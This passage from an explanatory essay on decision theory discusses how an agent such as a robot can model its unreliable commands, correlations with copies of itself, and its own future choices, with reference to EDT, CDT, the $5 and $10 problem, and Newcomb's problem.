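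Now suppose that the "left" command works 90% of the time when the motor is cool and 50% of the time when it is warm. A model that ignores the motor's temperature has no single correct probability for "left", because the probability depends on how hard the robot has been working. The modeller can fix this by adding the motor's temperature to the state. This doubles the number of states from ten to 20 and gives the model 4 × 20 × 19 = 1,520 free probabilities, which is still tiny compared with the full table.

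Leaving the controller out of the model can also hide evidence. If the robot meets another robot with the same program, the model must include the other robot's likely choice and how often it matches the first robot's. Modellers can add this correlation without describing either controller, but EDT and CDT will still disagree about how to use it. A more accurate physical model can explain why the robots' choices match, but the robot still needs a rule for what to suppose about the other robot when it considers each option.

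This suggests a partial answer to Schwarz's question about deliberation. An agent can't find out what it will choose by running an exact simulation of itself until the simulation decides, because that simulation would have to run a simulation of its own, and so on. If the agent learned its choice in some other way, it could face the $5 and $10 problem. But it can use a physical model to learn almost everything else, including how often its commands fail and which other things share causes with its choices. A designer could run the full simulation in advance and give the agent a summary.

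An agent can also model its own later choices physically. Someone going to a party may know that alcohol impairs their judgement, and estimate that if they have four drinks, there is a 20% chance they will drive home. They can treat that future choice as an event with causes, and leave the car at home. Only their present choice has to be treated as an intervention from outside the model. This works well for the party, where nothing else depends on how they reach their decision about the car, but less well in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor has already responded to the causes of the choice, which the model leaves out.
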